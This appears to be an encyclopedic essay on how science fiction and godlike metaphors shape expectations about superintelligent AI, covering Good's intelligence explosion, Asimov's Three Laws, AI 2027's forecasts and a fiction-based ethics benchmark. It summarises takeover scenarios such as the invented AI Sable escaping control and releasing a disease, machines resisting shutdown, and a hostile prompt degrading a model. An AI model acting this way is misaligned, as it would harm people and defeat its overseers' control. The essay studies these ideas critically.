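# Science fiction and godlike images of superintelligent AI: how they shape expectations and what they leave out

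## Stories about thinking machines and how they reached AI research

A superintelligence is an AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People imagined such minds in myths, novels and films long before computers existed, and much of the language people use for superintelligence still comes from those stories. Researchers, company heads and journalists compare advanced AI with genies, golems, demons and gods, and they disagree about whether the comparisons help.

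An AI narrative is any story, fictional or presented as fact, in which an intelligent machine plays a part. This definition follows *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a joint report by the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The definition covers both a newspaper article about a chatbot and a Greek myth about a bronze giant.

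An intelligence explosion is the rapid, repeated gain in intelligence that some theorists expect once an AI can improve AI. The singularity is the point after which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us. Someone can believe in one and doubt the other, because how fast machines improve is a separate question from how far ahead people can predict. According to Hipple's *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (2020), the mathematician John von Neumann was apparently the first to use "singularity" for an irreversible effect of technology on culture. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the term to superhuman AI in 1983.

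Mythic framing means describing AI through an old story or figure, such as King Midas, a demon or the golem, a clay figure that sacred words bring to life in Jewish legend. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, put the golem in the title of his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). As Labowe-Stoll recounts in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, Wiener used the figure to warn against using the "magic" of automation for private profit or nuclear war.

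Godlike framing combines three claims about a superintelligence: that it would know everything, that it could do anything, and that no human could understand it. None of these implies the others. Medieval rumour credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question but had no power, and in some versions a terrified layman destroyed it. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, had great strength but no special wisdom. Someone who argues that a superintelligence would know far more than we do still has to argue separately that it could overpower us, or that we could never follow its reasons.

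### The stories, from Talos to *Her*

According to the Royal Society, the oldest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE. In it, Hephaestus, the lame god of smithing, has intelligent golden attendants who can speak and who serve him faithfully. In legend, Hephaestus also made Talos, who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates and invaders. Apollonius of Rhodes included Talos in the *Argonautica* in the third century BCE. The golem entered Jewish texts in the Middle Ages, and in later stories it protects the Jews of Prague until its maker loses control of it.

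Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the plot that most later stories either follow or resist. The creature is flesh, not machinery, but it turns on its maker, and Isaac Asimov later coined the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that creations will turn on their creators. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) set the revolt in a factory and introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers made of organic matter, who kill every human being except one. By 1931, Hugo Gernsback, founder of the first science fiction magazine, was already scolding writers "who should know better" for turning science into a Frankenstein monster, in an editorial that Hipple quotes. Asimov resisted the plot in the robot stories he collected as *I, Robot* (1950), whose machines obey three built-in laws.

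Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), which is less than a page long, is one of the plainest stories of a machine as god. Engineers wire together the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine that holds all the knowledge of all the galaxies. One engineer asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies, and when another engineer jumps for the switch, lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Hipple reads the story as an early meditation on the singularity, but that only partly fits. Brown's machine has a god's knowledge and a god's traditional weapon, the thunderbolt, but it isn't hard to understand, since all it does is answer a plain question and stop a man from turning it off.

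Television took up the theme in the original *Star Trek* (1966–1969), whose crew repeatedly meets peoples who worship a computer. In "The Return of the Archons", the ruler Landru is a machine that has carried on a dead leader's government for thousands of years, and Captain Kirk argues it into destroying itself. Hipple observes that a god in this series is simply a will that nobody can straightforwardly dispute, which defines a god by power alone.

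HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), frightened audiences with its intelligence. Earlier malevolent robots had relied more on brawn than on brain, as LAist notes in *Open the pod bay door, HAL*. HAL speaks calmly, kills most of the crew, and loses when the surviving astronaut disconnects its higher functions one by one. James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) gave the next generation its standard picture of a military AI that tries to exterminate humanity, and people who work on AI risk still dispute whether that picture helps or harms them. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a society of plenty. The operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) has no wish to rule anyone, and of all these machines it comes closest to being beyond human understanding. A lonely man falls in love with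 it, but it outgrows him and leaves with others of its kind for a place it cannot explain to him.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and the making of HAL

In 1951 Alan Turing, whose work helped found computer science, raised a worry already familiar from fiction: a thinking machine might turn out cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at well-chosen times, he expected humanity to feel greatly humbled. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, discusses the passage alongside HAL. In another talk from around the same time, Turing said he expected machines to take control eventually, and he referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines because they feared this would happen.

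I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime German ciphers at Bletchley Park, made the fuller argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

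Three years later Good sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. His vocabulary was half joking and openly religious. He called the machines "oracles", preferred a single one under the control of the United Nations, and wrote that humanity would at last have "an effective deus ex machina". If America and Russia each built one, Good wrote, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*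 (1966), American and Soviet defence computers do this, with much worse results.

The famous version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

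The early steps of Good's argument follow almost directly from his definition, but the explosion also requires the assumption that the difficulty of building a better machine does not grow faster than the machines' intelligence. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, although in 1962 he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and had called it only "odds on" that there was none. The machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, not omniscient or omnipotent.

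Good ended the passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints in full, by saying it was curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." When Banks interviewed him for *A Conversation with I. J. Good* in the 1990s, though, Good said that two things had provoked the paper: the Perceptron, an early neural network that he had evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Fiction had kept the worry alive, but his reasons for thinking that someone might build the machine came from engineering and psychology.

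Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers who quote Good's argument often leave out its proviso that the machine be docile. They also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, where Good wrote that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good's long-time assistant told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

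Within a few years, ideas were also passing from research back into film. Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be in 2001, according to Garfinkel, a journalist who revisited the film for *Wired* in 1997. Kubrick consulted experts, including Marvin Minsky of MIT, a pioneer of AI research. In 2011, in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled Kubrick asking whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky said he had replied that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying.

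Jeremy Bernstein gave a more optimistic account in an article he wrote while the film was in production, which Afflictor excerpts. He reported that Kubrick asked whether the things he had planned for his computers were likely by 2001, and was pleased to learn that they were. Bernstein is probably the better guide to what Kubrick took away, because Minsky spoke more than forty years later, knowing how the forecast had turned out.

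Good, a statistician who had recently told his colleagues to take science fiction seriously, also advised Kubrick. A photograph printed with Banks's interview shows him at the studio during production, though archivists at Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, write only that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. Clarke's novel gives Good an explicit role in HAL's fictional origins. In a passage that the IEEE Computer Society quotes in *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how neural networks can replicate themselves, so that engineers can grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops.

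### Hope, fear and control

The stories differ in plot but share a few hopes and fears. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four pairs, each made up of a hope and a related fear. Immortality, or living far longer, is paired with inhumanity, the fear that whoever lives on will no longer be the same person. Ease, in which machines do the work, is paired with obsolescence, in which nobody needs the worker any more. Gratification, in which AI gives people what they want, is paired with alienation, in which people stop needing one another. Dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over others, is paired with uprising, in which AI turns against its owners.

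In Cave and Dihal's account, whether each hope becomes its paired fear depends on who is in control, as the stories above help to show. In *R.U.R.*, governments demand more robots to strengthen their armies, and dominance becomes uprising when the robots stop obeying. The robots also make people superfluous, because the shareholders who decide how many to build are not the ones who lose their work. The lover in *Her* has a perfect companion but no say in whether she stays. For someone kept alive by machinery, the hope of immortality lasts only while they, rather than the machinery, control what they become.

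A survey of this kind shows what writers have imagined. Cave and Dihal also argue that such perceptions, which may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology", can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, but no collection of stories can establish that causal claim.

Control also came up in the work of the Royal Society and its partners, who held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. One analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI. A broader criticism from the workshops was that popular narratives in the English-speaking West give intelligent machines human bodies, swing between utopia and catastrophe, and come from too narrow a range of authors. Stories give these machines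 human bodies because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors.

That complaint about bodies hardly applies to the godlike machines, since Brown's supercalculator, HAL, the Minds and the voice in *Her* have no human form, but the complaint about extremes fits most of them very well. The organisers thought that narratives can inspire researchers and open up debate about alternative futures, but can also create false expectations that are hard to overturn. They considered controlling public narratives neither achievable nor desirable. These are opinions from expert discussion, which the organisers themselves distinguish from a systematic review, so their conclusions about the effects of stories still need testing.

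### Where the disagreement lies

Some writers think fiction helps people think about AI, because a good story lets them work through a situation before they have to live in it. Others think fiction misleads, because authors choose events for their drama and readers then treat the invented events as if they had happened. Defenders of godlike language say it suits minds that may be far beyond ours, and that plainer words would understate the gap. Critics say such language is religion or salesmanship, and that it hides the choices of the people who build and sell the systems.

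Some of this disagreement is about taste, but much of it depends on facts. Whether fiction helps or misleads depends on whether it changes what the public expects of AI and what researchers, executives and governments do about it. It also depends on how the stories affect AI systems themselves, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of text that includes these stories. Whether godlike language is apt depends on whether humans could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, and on how much power it could gain through intelligence alone, without money, machinery or allies.

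## The case for using fiction to think about AI

People who defend fiction as a way of thinking about AI usually treat a story as a thought experiment. The writer chooses a rule or a technology, puts it in a specific setting with specific people, and works out what would happen. An abstract rule such as "the machine must obey orders" leaves out who gives the order, how urgent it is, and what the machine knows. The writer has to supply these details to make a plot, and in doing so often finds a case the rule doesn't cover.

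In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky says, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." Javorsky directs the futures program of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. In the same article, Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at Berkeley, values fiction because it need not match current technology, so people are free to experiment in public. Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* sets out the usual academic defence of fiction before attacking it. On that view, stories bring more kinds of people into arguments about AI and make a scenario specific enough for them to judge. Spelling out a fear may show that it is unfounded, or may lend credibility to one that sounded far-fetched.

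Such an exercise can show that an outcome is possible, in the sense that the starting assumptions don't rule it out. It can also show that a rule is incomplete. The claim that robots following certain rules will always be safe and useful covers every case, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, even an invented one. But the counterexample is only as good as its assumptions. If the disaster depends on impossible physics or an implausibly incompetent engineer, readers learn little about the rule. A reasonable check is to change the invented details and see whether the same failure follows.

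A story can't show how likely an outcome is, because its author chose the events. Even a thousand stories about robot revolts can't show how likely a revolt is. Estimating a probability requires considering all the other ways things could have gone, and a single plot leaves those out.

### "Runaround" and the Three Laws

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to state Asimov's three Laws of Robotics together. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov developed the laws piecemeal. According to the encyclopedia article *Three Laws of Robotics*, his first two robot stories don't mention them, and he added the clause about inaction because of a satirical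 poem by Arthur Hugh Clough.

In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have just reached Mercury, where the photocell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing. They need selenium for the repair, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and when Donovan plots its radio signal, he finds that it is circling the pool.

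Powell works out why. The Laws act in a robot's brain as "potentials" of varying strength, and an order normally outweighs the threat of damage. But Speedy is an advanced model, "as expensive as a battleship", so its makers strengthened the Third Law. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's potential. Carbon monoxide seeps from the ground near the pool and corrodes iron, which robots are mostly made of.

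Let *c* be the push of the order, which is the same everywhere, and *k·d(r)* the push of self-preservation, where *d(r)* is the danger at distance *r* from the pool and *k* is the weight the robot gives to its own safety. Speedy advances where *c* is larger than *k·d(r)* and retreats where it is smaller. Because the danger grows as *r* shrinks, a low *c* and a high *k* make the two pushes equal at some distance short of the pool, and Speedy circles the pool at that distance.

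The engineers' first remedy fails for the same reason. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, to raise the danger around Speedy and drive it back. Speedy retreats, but this only moves the point of balance outward, and the robot returns to its old circle as the gas drifts away. Powell then walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive by himself. The First Law now applies and overrides the other two, so Speedy carries him to the shade. The men later send it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in forty-two minutes.

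Nothing in Speedy has broken down. As worded, the Second Law always outranks the Third, but the manufacturer built that ranking out of adjustable strengths, and two adjustments that each looked sensible cancelled it. A strict ranking wouldn't clearly have been better, since Speedy might then have walked into the gas and corroded before it could bring anything back. The First Law couldn't help earlier because Donovan gave no hint in his order that lives depended on the errand. It also causes a problem during the rescue, when an older, slower robot also sets off to save Powell and ignores his direct order to stay away. Any other hazard that gets worse closer to the pool would stall Speedy in the same way.

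All this makes the Laws more useful as a study of how rules fail than as a proposal for real machines. In a 2008 article, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that they are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, partly because they let people order a robot to damage itself for no good reason. That would wrong the robot if it had moral standing, and might make those people crueller to one another even if it had none. In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods objected that the Laws assume robots can make moral judgements, and proposed replacements that begin with the duties of the people who deploy the machines.

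Walton suspects that science fiction may be an especially bad place to think about AI, because its writers mostly imagine machines unlike today's AI. Most current systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and people make choices at every stage, from the training method to the marketing. Walton looks mainly at short fiction of the past decade and finds writers still asking whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. When they do borrow from current research, the result can be muddled. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the robot narrator's brain, as though Klara were as opaque as a trained model, even though Klara can explain its own thoughts and often does. Many of the harms that worry Walton, such as automated decisions that deepen inequality, have no good counterpart in a story about an uprising.

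That complaint is fair for much of the genre, since a thought experiment tests only the machine its writer imagined. It applies less to "Runaround", because a developer who trains a system towards several aims at once still has to decide how much each aim counts, even if nobody writes the aims down as laws.

### Forecasting by story

Some forecasters now write stories about the next few years and invite people to check them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows AI from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario as a game, and on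 comments from more than 100 readers. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a story for reasons close to the general case for thought experiments. Having to work out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They also thought that most claims about the future are too vague to check, so they included dates and numbers. They compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go, which is impossible to do well but which armies rehearse anyway. Kokotajlo had already written a scenario in 2021 that foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed the publication date could mistake that earlier scenario for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

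*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. The authors have since graded their early predictions twice, first in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and then in an August 2026 update on the project's blog.

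| Date in the story | Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | The best score was 74.5% |
| Mid-2025 | Leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth that by October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached a rate of about $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3–9 months | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
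| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the coding in AI research | The authors call this section "very on-point" |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research | The authors have seen no sign of it |
| Mid-2026 | Best Chinese models trail by about six months | They trailed by about seven |

In February the authors estimated that progress on their numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the story. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power; averaging the predictions individually gave 75%. By August they had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They calculate that at 75% of the story's pace, AI would become so useful for coding in mid-2027 that a leading company would rather lose all of its human programmers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his own median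 forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *AI 2027*, by late 2026 the stock market is up 30% on the year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, 10,000 people have protested in Washington, and the Pentagon is quietly signing contracts with OpenBrain. These details come from the first half of the text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI Futures Project had not publicly graded them by late November 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. It found that professional forecasters, the public and AI researchers had all underestimated AI progress, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* therefore made the less common error of expecting too much.

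This is a respectable record, but it supports the storytelling less than it seems to. AI 2027 based its predictions up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power and test scores, and said that this part was much better grounded than the rest. The clearest miss among the events in the plot is the Chinese nationalisation drive, which could not have been extrapolated from a trend. The theft of OpenBrain's model, the intelligence explosion and both endings are set in 2027 or later. Everything in the plot after 2026 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and in August the authors found that this speed-up was much smaller than in the story, partly because they had overestimated it at the start.

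The dates also rested on models that few readers would have examined. The pseudonymous critic titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, described the main piece as a short story and attacked the calculations behind it at length. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly reply, identifies one main target of the critique as the forecast's superexponential curve for the length of coding task that AI can complete, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, released an improved model, but titotal thought that most of the objections still stood. The authors later found an error in a graph they had shared. Progress on the length of coding tasks ran at 0.66 times the speed predicted by the line in that graph, but 1.04 times the speed predicted by the model's central line.

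Each detail in such a story makes it more convincing but lowers the odds that all of it comes true, so readers can fall into the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one. The title *AI 2027* added to the problem by naming a year. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were later. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by laying out five scenarios side by side, including one in which AI stops improving. This keeps readers from mistaking one storyline for the forecast, but it doesn't give them a single detailed account to check against events.

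Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a story differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Part of the book follows an invented AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as made up and only the ending as a forecast. They compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that a far stronger player will win without knowing the moves in advance.

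This spares them a wrong prediction like the one *AI 2027* made about China, but it also means that no event short of the disaster could count against the story. The story is useful as a thought experiment for someone who thinks that a program without a body could never hurt anybody. It can't show that the ending is close to certain, so that claim depends on the arguments in the rest of the book.

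### Old plots as test questions

Roboticists at Google DeepMind have used existing stories more literally, as an ethics test for AI models that may one day control robots. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws on 824 works, including films, television, novels and 95 science books. The researchers had a language model list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical decision, then recall each key moment, describe what the machine did, and generate better and worse alternatives.

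This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. One question puts the model in the position of HAL, with an astronaut outside the ship asking it to open the pod bay doors. In another, WALL-E, a waste-compacting robot on a deserted Earth, finds a green sprout. The evaluation used only 51 questions and 264 answers, for which people judged which decisions they would want the machine to make.

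The machines in the original stories made decisions that people approved of 21.2% of the time. A current language model scored 79.4%, and 95.8% when given a "constitution", a list of rules generated from the same fiction. With a hostile prompt meant to make it misbehave, the model scored 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one.

The contrast between fictional and real machines is poor evidence that real ones are safe. Writers have their machines make bad decisions because plots need them, so the 21.2% mostly reflects the demands of drama. Recognising that HAL should have opened the doors is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with nobody watching, and the internet text used to train a model probably includes a good deal about HAL. The researchers kept only answers on which their human judges reached consensus, which gives a clear standard but removes the dilemmas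 that divide people.

Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes got plots wrong. For example, it gave the wrong motive for the nuclear strike by Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*. They argue that this hardly matters, because an altered scenario can be just as hard to decide. That seems right, since a thought experiment has to be coherent but doesn't have to match the original plot.

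The rules cause more trouble, because they repeat patterns from the stories. One rule the model derived from *R.U.R.* forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which would let it fight people to save itself. Asimov's ordering of the Laws prevents this. The researchers used software to amend such rules and remove duplicates, but it compared only two rules at a time, which they list as a limitation. The Three Laws would probably pass such a check. Speedy got stuck because of how strongly two of the Laws acted in one place, which nobody could have seen from their wording.

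The constitutions also ranked among the best on a separate test built from real-world images and hospital injury reports, which is better evidence for the method. Rules drawn from fiction can evidently help a model choose well in ordinary situations. The researchers still warn against relying on them where a robot must be guaranteed safe.

### Commissioned hope

When the Future of Life Institute began talking about AI risk, Javorsky recalls, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. The institute has since paid people to imagine other futures. For its worldbuilding competition, teams from several disciplines designed futures in which advanced AI goes well. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also worked with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society and others to set up a contest for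 television scripts, first held in 2022. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves all residents equally, and follows them as they are shaken by the first murder in a generation.

Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future that nobody has pictured. Imagining a world where growth no longer depends on human work also forces writers to ask what would give people's lives meaning. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) gives another reason to write something besides warnings. It cites François Truffaut's remark that every film about war ends up being pro-war, and argues that stories of AI disaster likewise make building AI look thrilling. If so, another Frankenstein story may do little to deter anyone from building it. Some researchers also want hopeful stories as training text for AI systems.

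A contest for hopeful futures fixes the ending in advance. Asimov could let his rules fail, but a contestant who has to end somewhere pleasant has a motive to skip the step where things would go wrong. In a world where a central AI shares out goods fairly, for example, the hard part is who controls the AI and what happens when they disagree. Cave and Dihal found that control separated each hope about AI from its matching fear, but imagining this world means assuming that control is settled. The winning scriptwriter needed a murder to get a story going, and hopeful worlds tend to be vaguer than dreadful ones.

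The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is an attempt at a hopeful story that includes the steps leading to its outcome. Its writers, several of whom also worked on *AI 2027*, call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises that decade: the two countries verify that neither is starting an intelligence explosion, researchers work on keeping AI under control, and the economy roughly doubles each year. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls *AI 2040* a wish list.

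Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader who commented on the announcement admired the scenario's detail but thought its politics rested on unstated assumptions. By 2028 in the scenario, political leaders see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China, and the reader found it hard to believe that actual politicians would think this way. The reader also noticed that the scenario covers many possibilities but not one where the American government takes over the AI companies, although it has legal powers it could use to do so.

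## The case that fiction misleads

Critics of fiction mostly accept that a reader can learn from "Runaround" that a set of rules has a gap in it. They object that readers usually also come away with a picture of what intelligent machines want and how the future will go, though the story gave them no reason to believe it. Several mechanisms could produce this effect, some in how people reason about stories and others in which stories writers choose to tell.

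### Invented events as evidence

Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone cites in an argument as if it had happened. Yudkowsky first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

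Yudkowsky argues that some people treat films as historical cases even though they don't believe the films are true. Fans of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask, "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if recalling what happened to a medieval city-state, and wonder whether history will repeat itself.

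Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't raise intelligence much, because a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* has such a link and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist and who was, at most, weak evidence of what Vinge thought.

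A novelist also has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can put 30% on one and 20% on another. Even the most careful novelist must therefore commit to hundreds of details that no evidence supports, such as which weapon the hero carries and through which door. Yudkowsky adds that people then give all those details a short label, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and discuss them as if they were one idea.

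To explain what is wrong with starting from such a label, he counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose a scenario as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, begins with odds of about one in 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, a probability of 20%. Six more bits would make them sixteen to one, or 94%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and anyone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. The question also brings robot armies and a long war to mind, so people argue about who would win instead of asking how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people set up the first one.

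The psychology is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly affect people's probability estimates, and asked how much damage a two-hour film could do. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many of the best-known findings of this kind. The essay's logical objection still holds, because an invented event is not an observation, even if it has little influence on what people believe.

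### Disasters too dull to film

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories and underestimate the rest. Bostrom's example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots, but the film "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so few people make films like it and the outcome comes to seem far-fetched.

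Bostrom would correct for this bias by assigning less probability to exciting disasters and more to boring ones, and he thought the total risk of extinction might go up as a result. People sometimes cite the bias to calm fears about AI, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion. He called research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy" and found the data on bias ambiguous, so his argument suggests which way to correct our estimates but not by how much.

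Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, use a version of the idea to argue for less worry. They borrow "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whom followers credit with superhuman powers, and extend it to threats such as Skynet, which has a charisma that climate change lacks. If people have a "finite pool of worry", as the psychologist Elke Weber argues, attention to Skynet leaves less for duller dangers.

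Agar and Vilaça propose a useful test, which is to ask whether people who have started to worry more about a threat have received any new evidence about it. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus destroys civilisation, made many viewers wonder whether fungi could do that. Viewers would have good reason to worry more if a well-researched paper showed that this family of fungi had begun to infect mice, but not because the series was well acted. Agar and Vilaça say they haven't estimated how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can show that some of the worry about it has a bad cause, but not that there is too much of it. They accept that a film can also push concern closer to the right level. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have done this for climate change, even though no climate scientist takes its plot seriously.

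Some versions of the danger from superintelligence make better stories than others. A war against Skynet, with a resistance and a hero, is exciting. Yudkowsky fears a machine so much cleverer than its opponents that it would win before they knew there was a fight, which would leave little for a film to show. Slow failures are harder still to dramatise. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that catastrophe may come from many social and natural processes acting together, most of which look too minor on their own to deserve attention. Good-story bias leads people to neglect both sudden defeat and slow failure.

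### What a plot needs from its machines

Contrary to the usual account, Isabella Hermann of the Technical University of Berlin argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) that the demands of drama shape the AI in films more than AI inspires the drama. Most AI films follow one of two storylines, in which a robot tries to become more human or a computer system wants to rule. In both, the machine has desires, because audiences can't follow a character without them.

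A film also needs faces and voices. In *Ex Machina* (2015), a programmer falls in love with a robot called Ava, who deceives him and escapes. The audience has to understand that Ava is a robot and then forget it, as the programmer does, so the filmmakers cast an actress and added the machinery with visual effects. They made this choice for the story, so it is no guide to what engineers can or should build.

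The villain's plan usually has to be beatable as well. In *The Matrix*, the machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls this purpose highly unlikely, but it gives the machines a reason to keep billions of people alive, and the plot requires some of them to rebel.

Science fiction tends to leave out engineers and managers. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's inventor builds one robot after another alone in a stylish laboratory in the wilderness. Hermann borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be the way they are without human intervention. Real systems depend on the people who design, monitor and maintain them, few of whom would hold an audience's attention, and on the institutions that deploy them.

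Some of these distortions exaggerate the danger, and others understate it. A machine with a grudge seems more hostile than there is reason to expect, but a human face makes it seem easier to read, and a convenient flaw in its plan makes it seem easier to stop. Someone who assumes that films only exaggerate, and so worries less, will correct for the hostility but underestimate even further how hard the machine would be to stop.

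### Metaphors that people read as forecasts

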